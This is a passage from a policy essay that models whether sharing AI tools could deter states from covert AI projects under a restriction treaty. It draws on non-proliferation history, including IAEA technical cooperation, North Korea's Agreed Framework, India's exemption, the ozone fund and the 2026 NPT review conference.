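| The tool doubles the project's chance of success | 0.10 | 0.10 | 7.9 |
| The tool does so, but inspection comes with it | 0.10 | 0.25 | 3.7 |

A tool worth 5 per period would keep the state in the treaty if it didn't help the project. If it doubled the project's chance of success, the state would accept the tool and cheat. The same tool would keep the state in the treaty if it came with inspectors who raised the chance of detection to 0.25. That chance has to rise to about 0.24 just to offset the tool's help to the project.

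Nuclear power may be a precedent. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* argues that such programmes increase a state's technical ability to build weapons, but also make a parallel weapons programme easier to detect and sanctions more costly. In the example, that would raise p, q and the amount the state stands to lose. Peh and Park, in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, also treat detection as a critical function of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, even in the case of North Korea.

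AI inspectors would have less physical material to count, so an increase from 0.10 to 0.25 may be optimistic. A tool that scientists use over the internet would not by itself reveal a covert project in another building, so the supplier would have to make access to the country's data centres a condition of the deal.

### Why the supplier must be able to withdraw the benefit

Suppose that the supplier hands over a copy of the model's weights and can never take it back. The state then receives g in every period whether it complies or cheats. The benefit appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so the state complies only if:

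c ≥ δ(pV − qL)

In the example, this requires 2 to be at least 7.2, which is false, so the state cheats. A permanent gift makes no difference, whether it is worth 5, 50 or 500 per period, unless it helps the project, in which case it makes cheating more attractive. To deter cheating without a benefit that can be withdrawn, the treaty would have to raise the penalty from 20 to about 78, or the chance of detection from 0.10 to about 0.39.

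A permanent gift could still persuade a state to sign, and it might create goodwill or make the state rich enough to care less about the prize. But the state has no reason to comply for the sake of something it will keep anyway. Once a delivery of chips has arrived, for example, only the next shipment counts towards g.

In practice a state would usually lose only part of the benefit. It might have trained its own engineers, copied some of the tool's abilities or found a second supplier. If it could keep half the value after a breach, the threshold would double to about 7.7, and if it could keep three-quarters, the threshold would reach 15.4. A supplier should therefore count only what the state would lose, and a popular tool with close substitutes may have almost no deterrent value.

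The supplier also has to know about the breach. If a successful project stayed secret and the benefit continued, the threshold would be about 5.8 instead of 3.9, because the state would then lose the benefit only if its project were discovered.

A supplier that can cut off a tool may be unwilling to, because doing so would harm patients and businesses. This is similar to what economists call the Samaritan's dilemma, in which people may make less effort to help themselves if they know that a donor will not let them suffer. *The Samaritan bureaucracy in international transfers* uses this model to explain how aid organisations' commitment to giving can have perverse effects. If a government thought the supplier had only an even chance of carrying out its threat, the threshold would again double. A supplier might do better to withdraw industrial tools first and leave medical ones running, provided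 the industrial tools were valuable enough.

### Technology compared with money

A shared tool could help a covert AI project more directly than money would, which raises the question of why states would offer technology at all. Spaniel (2022), in *Scientific intelligence, nuclear assistance, and bargaining*, addresses the same puzzle for nuclear aid, which speeds up the work that donors want to prevent. He argues that donors can judge a recipient's technical ability by seeing how well it uses the help, and then decide how much else to offer. Sometimes this information is worth the bargaining power they give up.

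Suppliers may offer too little because they underestimate a state's competence. Spaniel shows that assistance can cause proliferation if suppliers believe a recipient is competent but then see a misleading sign that it is not. In the example, a state with a 0.10 chance of success needs a benefit of 7.9 to comply. If its supplier thought its chance was 0.05, the supplier might offer 4, and the state would cheat.

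An AI supplier that hosts a protein-design tool might learn a good deal by watching how foreign scientists use it. But their skill with the tool is weak evidence about whether their country has a team that can train a general system. The country's most capable engineers might never use the tool, and a government that wanted to look harmless could keep them away from it.

AI tools have one advantage over cash, which is that a supplier that has already built a good tool may be able to provide it to another country for much less than it is worth there. A tool worth 8 to the recipient might cost the supplier 1, whereas 8 in cash costs 8. This favours offering tools that are valuable to a health service or a power grid but of little use in training AI systems.

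International agencies can change what suppliers choose to offer. Spaniel has written separately on the perverse incentives of international institutions, and extending the author's illustration shows how one might arise. Suppose a supplier knows that four states in five need a benefit of 3.9 and one in five needs 7.9, but cannot tell them apart. If a covert project would cause the supplier 30 in harm, the higher offer is worth making because it costs an extra 4 and prevents an expected harm of 6. Now suppose an agency helps the supplier defend itself and halves the harm to 15. The expected harm falls to 3, so the supplier switches to the lower offer, and the fifth of states that need 7.9 begin to cheat.

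### States that threaten to build

A bargain that offers larger benefits to states that pose a greater threat gives states a reason to look threatening. In the example, a state that raised its chance of success from 0.05 to 0.10 before signing would double the benefit needed to keep it from defecting. It could do this by buying chips and hiring engineers, and could present both as ordinary economic policy.

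According to *Threatening Proliferation* (Volpe, 2018), US intelligence observed in 1975 that a handful of American allies had used the threat of nuclear proliferation to seek concessions. Australia, West Germany, Italy and South Korea demanded more military help and firmer defence commitments at various times, while Japan sought the return of Okinawa. According to an earlier Carnegie Endowment paper (2017), Italy and Japan applied pressure by threatening to keep their civil nuclear programmes free of restrictions. A lagging state could apply similar pressure by refusing to put its data centres under a treaty.

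This tactic has limits. Volpe's chapter, also published by the Carnegie Endowment (2018), describes a "Goldilocks zone" that a state enters when it first becomes able to produce material for a bomb. Further progress adds less and less bargaining power, because the state finds it harder to convince others that it will stop if it gets what it wants. An AI programme might reach the point of diminishing returns sooner, because a promise to stop training general systems would be harder to verify than a promise to stop enriching uranium.

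Benson and Wen find another limit in a model where a rival makes its offer without knowing whether the state has armed or how much it values weapons. A state cannot profit from a plan to always arm just to sell the weapons. If it expected a payment, it would save money by staying unarmed and taking the payment anyway, but a rival that knew this would offer nothing. The rival pays only when it is unsure whether the state has armed. A lagging state would therefore profit from keeping others unsure about its AI projects. A treaty could reduce that advantage by requiring every state to declare its chips and training runs before discussing benefits.

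A large common fund could make extortion worse. Bayer and Urpelainen (2013), in *Funding global public goods*, model a country that knows donors will form a multilateral fund for projects with worldwide benefits. Because the benefit to everyone counts in the fund's decisions, the country can demand a much higher price than any single donor would pay. Donors can end up worse off than if they had committed never to form the fund.

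Suppliers could make the bargain harder to exploit by basing benefits on population or income, which a government cannot easily change to improve its bargaining position. This would also be fairer, but it would give harmless states too much and might give too little to the states most able to defect. A treaty could combine a standard benefit for all members with private deals for a few dangerous ones, but other members would probably find out about the deals, and some would try to qualify for them.

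### The value of superintelligence

V, set here at 200, matters more than any other number in the example. Each additional 100 adds about 3.3 to the benefit needed per period, so a government that put V at 2,000 would need about 64. If leaders believed that superintelligence would give them permanent control over their rivals, no plausible set of medical and industrial tools would be enough to keep them from defecting.

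Making the project less likely to succeed would work much better. With V at 2,000 and the other numbers unchanged, the state would comply without any benefit if its chance of success fell to about 0.2 percent per period. Limits on chips would therefore be the main deterrent for a very ambitious government. Shared tools could still help deter governments less sure the prize was worth having.

Superintelligence also differs from a bomb in that its owner might lose control of it. Suppose a government values a superintelligence it controls at 1,000 and one that escapes at −1,000. If it thinks it has a 60 percent chance of keeping control, V is 200, as in the example. At 54 percent, V is 80 and the state complies without any benefit, because the cost and the expected penalty outweigh the prize. Below 50 percent, V is negative and the government would not want the system even if the project were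 free and legal.

A small change in beliefs can therefore do as much as a valuable benefit to keep a state from defecting, so a leader might give up the least by sharing convincing evidence of danger. Safety research could have the opposite effect. If a shared tool made AI systems easier to control and raised the government's confidence to 70 percent, V would rise to 400 and the threshold to 10.5. Some safety tools could thus make a banned project more attractive, even though suppliers usually regard them as the safest kind to give away.

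The example also assumes that the leading states keep their word. A lagging state that expected them to cheat would value compliance less, because it might lose the benefit and also face a superintelligent rival. A larger benefit would not remove that fear unless the lagging state could also check what the leading states were doing.

### Patience and domestic politics

If δ is 0.7 instead of 0.9 and V and L stay the same, the threshold rises from 3.9 to 10.3. A government that expects to lose the next election or fears a coup may care little about benefits ten years away. But it may also care less about a prize that takes ten years to win, so impatience does not always favour cheating and is most dangerous when the prize seems close.

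*Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation* models states that first negotiate an agreement and then have to keep it. In the model, states that care more about the future are easier to hold to the terms, but they also have more reason to bargain hard and delay, because they will live with those terms for longer. A treaty meant to restrain AI for decades would give lagging states a strong reason to hold out for a better offer.

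The example treats a state as having one set of preferences. In a real government, the health ministry might receive the shared tool while the defence ministry ran the covert project, and the people who lost the benefit would have had no say in the decision to cheat. Suppliers could make the same tool a stronger deterrent by giving it to groups with political influence, such as large employers or the armed forces, though the armed forces are also the most likely to misuse it.

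Duck of Minerva (2013) describes a model in which domestic groups for and against compliance compete for control of policy. Pressure from an international institution works best when the groups are about equally strong. Supporters of compliance need little help if they are already winning, and outside pressure will probably not be enough if they are heavily outnumbered. If benefits work in the same way, a generous offer could change policy in a divided government but do almost nothing in one determined to build restricted AI.

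Domestic politics also affects what happens after inspectors catch a state. In the example, discovery ends the project permanently, but a real government could continue openly, and it would have less reason to stop once it had lost the benefit. Pauly (2021), in *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argues that states return to compliance more easily if they can deny having broken the rules, because their leaders avoid a political penalty at home for backing down. Dual-use technology makes such denials plausible. Suppliers could therefore suspend a benefit quietly and restore it once the project had stopped. But if the suspension were too short, the next government would have less to fear from cheating.

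## What the nuclear treaty's members received, and whether it kept them in

The history of the Non-Proliferation Treaty only partly shows whether the fear of losing technical help keeps states in a restriction treaty. Members have had a claim to help with peaceful nuclear technology since 1970, but the IAEA's aid programme has served members and non-members alike. When individual suppliers did make their help conditional, they usually threatened to withdraw other things as well, such as military protection.

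### How technical cooperation works

The IAEA's technical cooperation programme pays for equipment, training, fellowships and visiting experts. If a health ministry wants a radiotherapy machine and people trained to run it, its government sends the agency a request. The agency's secretariat selects the projects it considers worthwhile. Its safeguards department, which runs the inspections, reviews them for anything that might help a weapons programme. The 35-member Board of Governors then approves the technical cooperation programme.

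The programme was worth $1.4 million in 1962. By 2010 it had grown to $114 million and 890 projects, an average of about $128,000 each. According to AllMind's automated summary of an IAEA report, 452 projects were proposed for 2026 and 2027, and the Technical Cooperation Fund had received €70.6 million by the end of October 2025. That was 72.1 percent of the target, which implies a full target of about €98 million.

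Governments contribute to the fund voluntarily, and recipients pay a small share, which the IAEA calls national participation costs. The United States provides about a quarter of the programme's annual budget, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2009), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office. The programme is therefore vulnerable to a change in US policy. The agency's wider finances are also shaky. AllMind puts members' overdue regular dues at roughly €135 million, enough to endanger the agency's operations and payroll.

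Medicine and farming take the largest shares of the money, followed by nuclear and radiation safety. Doctors learn to treat cancer with radiation, for example, and plant breeders use it to produce hardier crops. Nuclear power and the fuel cycle, which includes uranium mining and fuel production, take a much smaller share. Most IAEA members have taken part in the programme. In 2024 the Vienna Group of Ten, a bloc of mostly European states with Australia, Canada and New Zealand, counted 146 participants, including 35 of the world's least developed countries. The IAEA had 180 members by 2025.

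A cancer ward can matter enormously to a poor country, but a nuclear weapons programme costs at least hundreds of millions of dollars. A government prepared to spend that much would hardly stop for fear of losing a few projects at $128,000 each. In the earlier compliance example, the benefit per period would be close to zero.

### Gaps in the review

The safeguards department's review is supposed to keep dangerous help out of the programme, and the United States also runs its own check. GAO auditors found that American reviewers had received more than a title for only 3 percent of the 1,565 proposed projects they examined for proliferation risk. A title is little help in judging that risk. Training chemists to handle irradiated material, for example, could prepare them to make medical isotopes or to separate plutonium.

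Most of the projects were probably harmless. GAO told Congress in 2011 that the vast majority had not involved sensitive nuclear materials or technology, although some help had gone to countries of proliferation concern. The weakness was that reviewers knew little about the projects when they had to decide on them. An agency that shared AI tools would find this problem harder, because a short description of a model reveals even less about what its users could do with it.

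In 1977, long before the audit, the IAEA stopped helping states with enrichment and reprocessing, the most dangerous items in the programme. This made the programme safer, but states that had joined the treaty on a promise of the "fullest possible exchange" could now claim less. Members of a tool-only treaty should expect similar withdrawals, because suppliers will begin sharing some tools before discovering that they are dangerous. A recipient could reasonably ask for a replacement of equal value whenever a supplier withdrew a tool for this reason.

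### Aid for states outside the treaty

Five states are outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty: North Korea, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan (University of Padova Human Rights Centre, *Is the Non-Proliferation Treaty heading toward its twilight years*). According to the American audit summary reproduced in Iran Watch's *Report on Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2009), India, Israel and Pakistan have received technical cooperation, including 166 projects for Pakistan, and neither the United States nor the IAEA had tried to exclude them.

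Part of the reason is that the IAEA is older than the treaty, and a state can belong to the agency without joining the treaty. The agency's statute also forbids political or military conditions on its help, except those the statute itself provides for. Officials therefore had a legal reason to judge a request from Pakistan on its technical merits.

Hostility to the United States did not disqualify a state either. Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria, which Washington then listed as sponsors of terrorism, together received more than $55 million from 1997 to 2007, an average of about $1.25 million a year each. Cuba joined the treaty only in 2002.

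A government that refused to sign the treaty thus gave up very little of this aid, and one that left the treaty but remained in the agency could have expected to keep it. Technical cooperation may have earned the agency goodwill or persuaded some states to accept inspections of particular projects, but it cannot have been a strong reason to stay in the treaty.

The agency has occasionally cut aid to punish a state. On 10 June 1994 its Board suspended all non-medical assistance to North Korea, which had been obstructing inspectors. North Korea left the agency three days later. In 2007, after the UN Security Council had restricted nuclear aid to Iran, the Board stopped 22 of the agency's 55 projects there, and Iran went on enriching uranium. Both decisions spared medical work, which was humane but made a small penalty smaller. Neither government changed course, but both were already far more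 determined than a typical lagging state would be, so these cases provide little evidence about whether the threat could deter a government with less at stake.

### Larger deals and whom they favour

Individual governments and their companies usually supply power reactors, research reactors and fuel. These deals are worth far more than an IAEA project, so they would give treaty members a stronger reason to comply if suppliers reserved them for states with good records.

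*Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann 2009) tested whether suppliers did so. It examined more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 to find out why one state agrees to help another. The data strongly supported three strategic motives: suppliers helped their allies, suppliers helped the enemies of their enemies, and democratic suppliers helped other democracies. Fuhrmann found very little support for the rival explanation that non-proliferation norms guided suppliers.

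If help follows alliances, a treaty member with the wrong allies may get little for its restraint, while a well-connected state can get help without joining. Signed agreements measure this help imperfectly, since some led to a working reactor and others to almost nothing. But the same pattern appears in AI, where America's rivalry with China led to the new chip licences for five other countries.

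Most of the period Fuhrmann studied came before a major change in the rules for nuclear exports. In 1992 the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting governments, agreed to sell reactors and fuel to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if it placed all its nuclear activities under safeguards. Almost every state that does so has joined the treaty. From then on, a government that stayed out usually did lose access to these valuable supplies, at least until the suppliers began to make exceptions.

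### Whether the treaty itself restrains states

Very few members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have ever tried to build nuclear weapons. This doesn't by itself show that the treaty restrained them, because states with no interest in the bomb had the least reason not to sign. South Africa, for example, dismantled its six finished weapons before joining in 1991. Argentina and Brazil joined in 1995 and 1998, after giving up the nuclear programmes that had worried their neighbours.

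Comparing members with non-members can make a treaty look effective when it has changed nobody's behaviour. Suppose that 80 uninterested states each have a 1 percent chance of starting a nuclear weapons programme, 20 tempted states each have a 40 percent chance, and joining the treaty does not alter these chances. If 76 of the uninterested states join but only 4 of the tempted ones do, about 3 percent of members would be expected to start a programme, compared with about 32 percent of non-members. The treaty would appear to cut the risk by a factor of about ten.

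A fair test has to compare members and non-members that wanted the bomb equally. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to do this by statistically adjusting for states' choice to join and for an estimate of each government's attitude to non-proliferation commitments. They found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons than comparable non-members. Jeffrey Kaplow's *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022) reaches a similarly favourable conclusion from statistics and case histories.

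These studies make it hard to argue that the treaty attracted only states that would have abstained from nuclear weapons anyway. Some doubt remains because nobody can directly observe how much a government in 1970 wanted a bomb, and the data might not distinguish a leader who privately intended to abstain from one who was undecided. Iraq and Libya also ran secret nuclear weapons programmes while they were members.

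If membership did restrain states, something other than shared technology could explain it. Joining also brings inspections and reassurance about neighbours' activities. It makes a later bomb programme a public breach of a promise, which gives domestic opponents an argument against it. Since Pakistan could get technical cooperation without signing, these other consequences of membership probably explain more of the restraint. A tool-only treaty might therefore keep some lagging states in with good inspections and very modest benefits, provided they believed that their rivals were complying too.

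### Taiwan and South Korea

Individual cases can show what a government thought it would lose. Taiwan ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 but continued secret work that could have led to a bomb. Canada had sold it a research reactor well suited to producing plutonium, and Taiwanese scientists were building a laboratory to separate the plutonium from the used fuel.

When American officials learned of this in the 1970s, they had exceptional leverage. American companies were supplying Taiwan's power reactors, which ran on enriched uranium from the United States, and Taiwan depended on American arms to defend itself against China. Taiwan promised in 1976 not to reprocess spent fuel. The following year, under further American pressure, it temporarily shut down the research reactor and dismantled the laboratory.

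The promise lasted about a decade, until scientists at the same institute began work on another reprocessing facility in the 1980s. One of the institute's deputy directors, Chang Hsien-yi, had been informing the CIA, and after he left for the United States in January 1988, Washington forced Taiwan to close the reactor for good. The threat worked both times only because American intelligence had discovered what Taiwan was doing, and it left the government willing to try again once the pressure eased.

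South Korea's President Park Chung-hee started a weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew one of its two army divisions from the country. His government arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. South Korea ratified the treaty in April 1975 under pressure from Canada, which was selling it a power reactor, but Park still wanted the plant. American officials then threatened to withhold financing for another power reactor and warned that the alliance was at risk. They also said closer civil nuclear cooperation was possible if he gave way. Park cancelled the purchase in January 1976.

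Canada's condition got South Korea into the treaty, which is what advocates of a technology-sharing bargain hope for. Making South Korea drop the reprocessing plant took a much larger threat. Nobody can separate the influence of the reactor finance from that of the American troops, though Park would probably have given up the finance if he had stood to lose nothing else. The AI equivalent would be a middle power that relied on the United States for both its chips and its defence. China has no such dependence, so a supplier could not expect the same threat to work there.

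Threats that stop a nuclear programme before it starts leave little trace, so the historical cases look worse than they should. Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that American threats have been most effective against states that depended on the United States, because those states mostly decided not to start. The governments that started anyway tended to have the least to lose, so sanctions against them usually failed. Shared AI tools could also discourage projects that nobody ever hears about. A treaty organisation would then struggle to prove to its funders that the tools were worth paying for.

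### North Korea's reactors

North Korea came closer than any other state to joining the treaty in exchange for technology. It joined in December 1985, after the Soviet Union offered to supply power reactors if it did. The Soviet Union had not built them when it collapsed six years later. North Korea put off the inspections that membership required, and when inspectors arrived in 1992, they found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. In March 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect.

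A second technology deal kept North Korea in the treaty. Under the Agreed Framework, which it signed with the United States in October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium reactor at Yongbyon, its reprocessing plant and two larger reactors under construction. In return, an international consortium would build two light water reactors with a combined capacity of about 2,000 megawatts. North Korea would also receive 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready.

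The choice of light water reactors was meant to limit the risk that North Korea would use them to make weapons. A light water reactor can produce plutonium, but its operator has to shut it down to remove the fuel, which inspectors would notice. North Korea could not make the enriched fuel on its own at the time, so the suppliers could have stopped the reactors by withholding it. The consortium would also not deliver the main nuclear components until North Korea had satisfied inspectors about its past nuclear work.

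The deal did restrain the plutonium programme. North Korea produced no new plutonium at Yongbyon for eight years, and it never finished the two larger reactors, which could have made enough for dozens of bombs a year. But it looked for another route to a weapon, and in October 2002 American officials accused it of running a secret enrichment programme. The consortium stopped the oil deliveries, and North Korea expelled the inspectors, restarted the reactor and left the treaty in January 2003. It tested a nuclear device in October 2006.

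Both sides had failed to deliver what the other expected. The first reactor was due in 2003, but workers poured its first concrete only in August 2002. By the time of the crisis, North Korea had no working reactor supplying its cities with electricity, so it could lose only the oil and a building site. A completed plant would have given the suppliers something much more valuable to withhold, though it might also have looked like a reward for cheating.

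Suppliers of AI tools could avoid part of this problem because they can provide access to a finished model within days. But data centres and power supplies take years to build, and a bargain that promised them only on completion would be as fragile as the North Korean one was in its early stages. Frequent deliveries would give a lagging state something to lose from the start.

The freeze also covered only specific buildings, so a government could stop one visible activity and collect its oil while continuing the same project elsewhere by a different method. A tool-only treaty that counted only large training runs would invite similar evasion, such as training at many small sites or improving a copied model.

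### India's exemption

India has never joined the treaty and tested nuclear devices in 1974 and 1998. Under the 1992 rule, the Nuclear Suppliers Group should have refused to sell it reactors and fuel, because it would not accept safeguards on its military facilities. After three years of American lobbying, the group gave India an exemption in September 2008. India agreed to put 14 of its 22 reactors under safeguards and to continue its voluntary pause in testing. It kept the other eight reactors outside inspection and did not have to give up any weapons.

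Supporters of the exemption argued that it brought more of India's nuclear industry under inspection and that three decades of exclusion had not stopped its weapons programme. Critics replied that states which had renounced the bomb, such as Brazil and South Africa, now got no better access to civilian technology in return than India, which had built one.

No member left the treaty after 2008, when India gained access to reactors without joining. This suggests that exclusive access was not the main thing keeping members in, but the evidence is limited because a small state that left could not have expected the same treatment. India was a huge market and a potential counterweight to China, so its exemption fits the strategic motives that Fuhrmann found in earlier agreements.

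The greater damage may be to future bargains. India waited 34 years after its first nuclear test for the exemption, but it got the reactors and kept its weapons. A near rival offered a place in a tool-only treaty could conclude that suppliers will eventually trade with any country too important to exclude. In Bas and Coe's model, that expectation is enough to make a state turn down an early offer. Suppliers could try to prevent this by promising never to make exceptions, but the Nuclear Suppliers Group had a similar rule and its members set it aside for India.

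### The ozone fund

The Montreal Protocol has a better record of buying participation. This 1987 treaty phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once used in refrigerators and aerosol cans. China and India initially refused to join. They were starting to buy refrigerators in large numbers, and they objected to paying for expensive substitutes to solve a problem that richer countries had caused.

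In 1990 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays poorer members' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. A refrigerator factory in a developing country, for example, can get money for new machinery, technology licences and training. Poorer members also got ten more years to phase out CFCs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and every country has since joined.

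Besides the fund, countries had a trade incentive to join, because the protocol bans members from trading in the controlled chemicals with non-members. A country that stayed out would have found it harder to buy them and would have lost export markets. Still, China and India had asked for financial help and joined soon after they got it. This is more direct evidence that assistance influences membership than anything in the history of technical cooperation.

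Recipients have influence over the money because developing countries hold seven of the fourteen seats on the fund's executive committee, and a decision that goes to a vote needs a majority of both developing and developed countries. The protocol also states that poorer members' ability to meet their obligations will depend on receiving the finance and technology. This gives them an accepted excuse for falling short if the donors fail to pay. Article IV of the nuclear treaty never gave the non-nuclear-weapon states such an excuse. In many later agreements, the fund released its money in instalments after checking that a country had reduced its use of the chemicals, so a government that fell behind risked losing the next payment.

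Some producers still cheated. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a chemical used to make insulating foam, had been rising for several years, although countries had reported ending its production by 2010. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the findings became public and Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers. Scientists detected the breach from air samples taken far from the factories, but nobody has a comparable way to detect a secret AI training run.

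The bargain was also easier to keep because donors could be generous without worrying that their help would make cheating much more rewarding. Learning to make refrigerators without CFCs brings no one closer to a weapon, and the fund normally required recipients to destroy the equipment they replaced. Illegal CFCs could earn a foam manufacturer some extra profit, but they gave the Chinese government no power over its rivals.

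Some narrow AI tools resemble the ozone technology. A flood-forecasting model would give a covert superintelligence project very little help, and a supplier could share it on much the same terms as a refrigerator design. A tool that writes excellent software is closer to enrichment technology. The ozone record is a good reason to set up a generous fund for sharing tools like the flood model, but it isn't evidence that sharing software-writing tools would be safe.

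### Article IV at the 2026 review conference

Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty meet roughly every five years to review it. The latest conference, in New York, ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed outcome, as did the 2015 and 2022 conferences. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that diplomats from 130 states attended. The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

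The final draft had a section on peaceful uses of nuclear energy, but the conference president, Vietnam's Do Hung Viet, never put the text forward for adoption. The conference therefore produced no agreed interpretation of Article IV and no new commitment to share technology. Members disagreed over what they were entitled to. *The NPT after New York* (2026), a commentary from the European Leadership Network, a London think-tank, describes Russia siding with Iran on access to enrichment technology and on export controls. The United States proposed Project ASCENT, a scheme to promote non-power uses of nuclear technology.

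The same division could easily arise over AI if a supplier offered a medical model to a government that had asked for the means to train its own.

Disagreement over peaceful uses did not cause the deadlock. In *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, Elbahtimy (2026) identifies the paragraph on Iran as the main obstacle on the last day. It called for a prompt return to compliance with safeguards and stated that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on naming Iran, and Iran refused. Flatoff and Kimball write that Iran also objected to the removal of language condemning American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded facilities.

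Many other members were angrier about disarmament. Under Article VI, all members promise to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, and non-nuclear-weapon states regard this as part of what they are owed in return for their own restraint. *A Broken Bargain*, from the British security think-tank BASIC, argues that they agreed to forgo nuclear weapons in return for both peaceful technology and this promise. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. At the conference, the five recognised nuclear powers worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft, according to Flatoff and Kimball.

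Better technical cooperation would not satisfy a government whose complaint is that the strongest states have kept their weapons. The same complaint could arise under a tool-only treaty if the leading states stopped training general systems but kept using the most powerful ones they already had, which lagging states could not legally build. Sharing narrow tools might soften the resentment for a while, but the leaders would probably need to accept visible limits of their own.

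Observers disagree about how much the failed conference matters. The European Leadership Network points out that most members still implement the treaty conscientiously, and that many non-nuclear-weapon states were ready to accept a text that neglected their priorities. Elbahtimy considers such reassurance misguided, because a treaty's strength depends on its political authority and on members continuing to invest in it. The drop in attendance supports his concern, as only four countries sent a minister to give their opening statement. In November, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) still listed peaceful uses among the issues dividing the treaty's members, alongside disarmament and non-proliferation.

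### Iran and the threat to leave

North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal from the nuclear treaty and gone through with it. Iran may become the second. It has belonged to the treaty since 1970 and has received IAEA technical cooperation and a Russian-built power reactor at Bushehr. The United States and Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026.

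Iranian politicians have moved in stages towards withdrawing from the treaty. Iran International's *Bill to quit NPT, overhaul nuclear policy submitted in Iran* (2026) dates one fast-track bill to 28 March, when parliament had not met since the start of the war. Lawmakers submitted another after the IAEA's Board voted in September to refer Iran to the UN Security Council for breaching its safeguards obligations. Al-Ahed News, an outlet linked to Hezbollah, reports in *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal* that 23 of the Board's 35 members supported the referral, while Russia, China and Niger opposed it.

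Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) described an intense debate among Iran's leaders and the public in mid-November. On 23 November Ebrahim Azizi, the chairman of parliament's national security committee, said that withdrawal bills were registered and that parliament could pass one urgently. He added that the country's top leadership would have to decide first, according to Vesti.bg's *Иранският парламент е готов спешно да приеме закон за излизане от ДНЯО* (2026). Iran was still a member then. The treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal, so other governments would have some time to bargain even if Iran decided to leave.

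The arguments for leaving are mostly about security. Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* quotes Ebrahim Rezaei, the same committee's spokesman, as saying the treaty "has brought us no benefit" and had failed to protect Iran from nuclear powers. Some of this is political positioning, and Iranian officials say they still do not intend to build a weapon. But the March bill also called for peaceful nuclear partnerships with members of the BRICS bloc and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, so Iran's lawmakers evidently hoped to keep receiving civilian help after leaving.

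More IAEA projects would do little to answer Rezaei's complaint, because the United States and Israel had bombed sites that Iran had opened to inspectors. A lagging state that signed the MIRI draft would have to declare its large data centres to a coalition that reserved the right to destroy dangerous ones. Before declaring them, the state would probably want a guarantee that members would not attack a declared site while inspectors still had access to it.

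## Whether peaceful nuclear assistance spread weapons capability

If the threat of losing nuclear aid rarely restrained governments, suppliers need to know whether the aid itself did harm. Training and equipment might have made a bomb cheaper to build for states that later wanted one. Since 2009 political scientists have tested this by checking whether states that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes. They disagree, partly because they count different kinds of help and partly because so few states have tried to build a bomb.

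### Civil cooperation agreements

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) makes the broadest case against nuclear aid. Using the same kind of data as in his study of suppliers' motives, Fuhrmann finds that countries that received peaceful assistance were later more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. Even help that suppliers regard as innocuous, such as training scientists or providing research and power reactors, raised the risk. He concludes that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist.

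A country that has trained physicists and built a reactor has already done part of the work of building a bomb. A new threat may then be enough to justify a weapons programme, even if it would not have justified starting one from scratch. In the compliance example, the aid makes a covert project more likely to succeed, and the threat raises the value of success.

Security threats, rather than the assistance itself, could explain the same pattern. A government that fears its neighbours may seek both nuclear help and a bomb, and suppliers tend to favour their allies and the enemies of their enemies, many of whom face threats. Statistical controls for rivalries and past conflicts remove some of this problem, but nobody has data on what leaders privately wanted.

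An agreement is also a poor measure of the help a country received. Miller points out that more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data, including Luxembourg, New Zealand, Iraq and Libya, signed agreements on nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. If such agreements still predict weapons programmes, the training and research that came with them may have been enough to help. Or the governments that signed them may already have been interested in nuclear technology for several purposes.

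Christoph Bluth, Matthew Kroenig, Rensselaer Lee and William Sailor criticized Fuhrmann's article in the journal that had published it, in an exchange that included Fuhrmann (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010, *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*). In his own research, Kroenig attributes the spread of weapons capability to a much narrower class of help.

### Enrichment, reprocessing and bomb designs

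Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* (2010) studies what he calls sensitive nuclear assistance, meaning help with enrichment, reprocessing or weapon design. He finds that recipients were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons than similar states that received no such help. For example, France secretly helped Israel build a reactor and a reprocessing plant from the late 1950s, and China gave Pakistan enough highly enriched uranium for a few bombs in the early 1980s.

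Much of Kroenig's evidence concerns governments that knowingly helped a friendly state get the bomb, since a supplier of bomb fuel knows what it is for. This evidence doesn't show that supplying a power reactor or radiotherapy training has the same effect. Civil and military assistance were harder to tell apart before the late 1970s, when suppliers still openly offered reprocessing plants as civil technology.

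Even sensitive nuclear assistance can help a recipient less than it appears to. Hymans (2011), in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, criticises the assumption that recipients gain everything suppliers provide. He cites Liu Yanqiong and Liu Jifeng, who studied Soviet aid to China's bomb project and found that Soviet technicians shared little of their practical knowledge. A recipient may also be able to run a finished plant but lack the organisation to do anything more with it.

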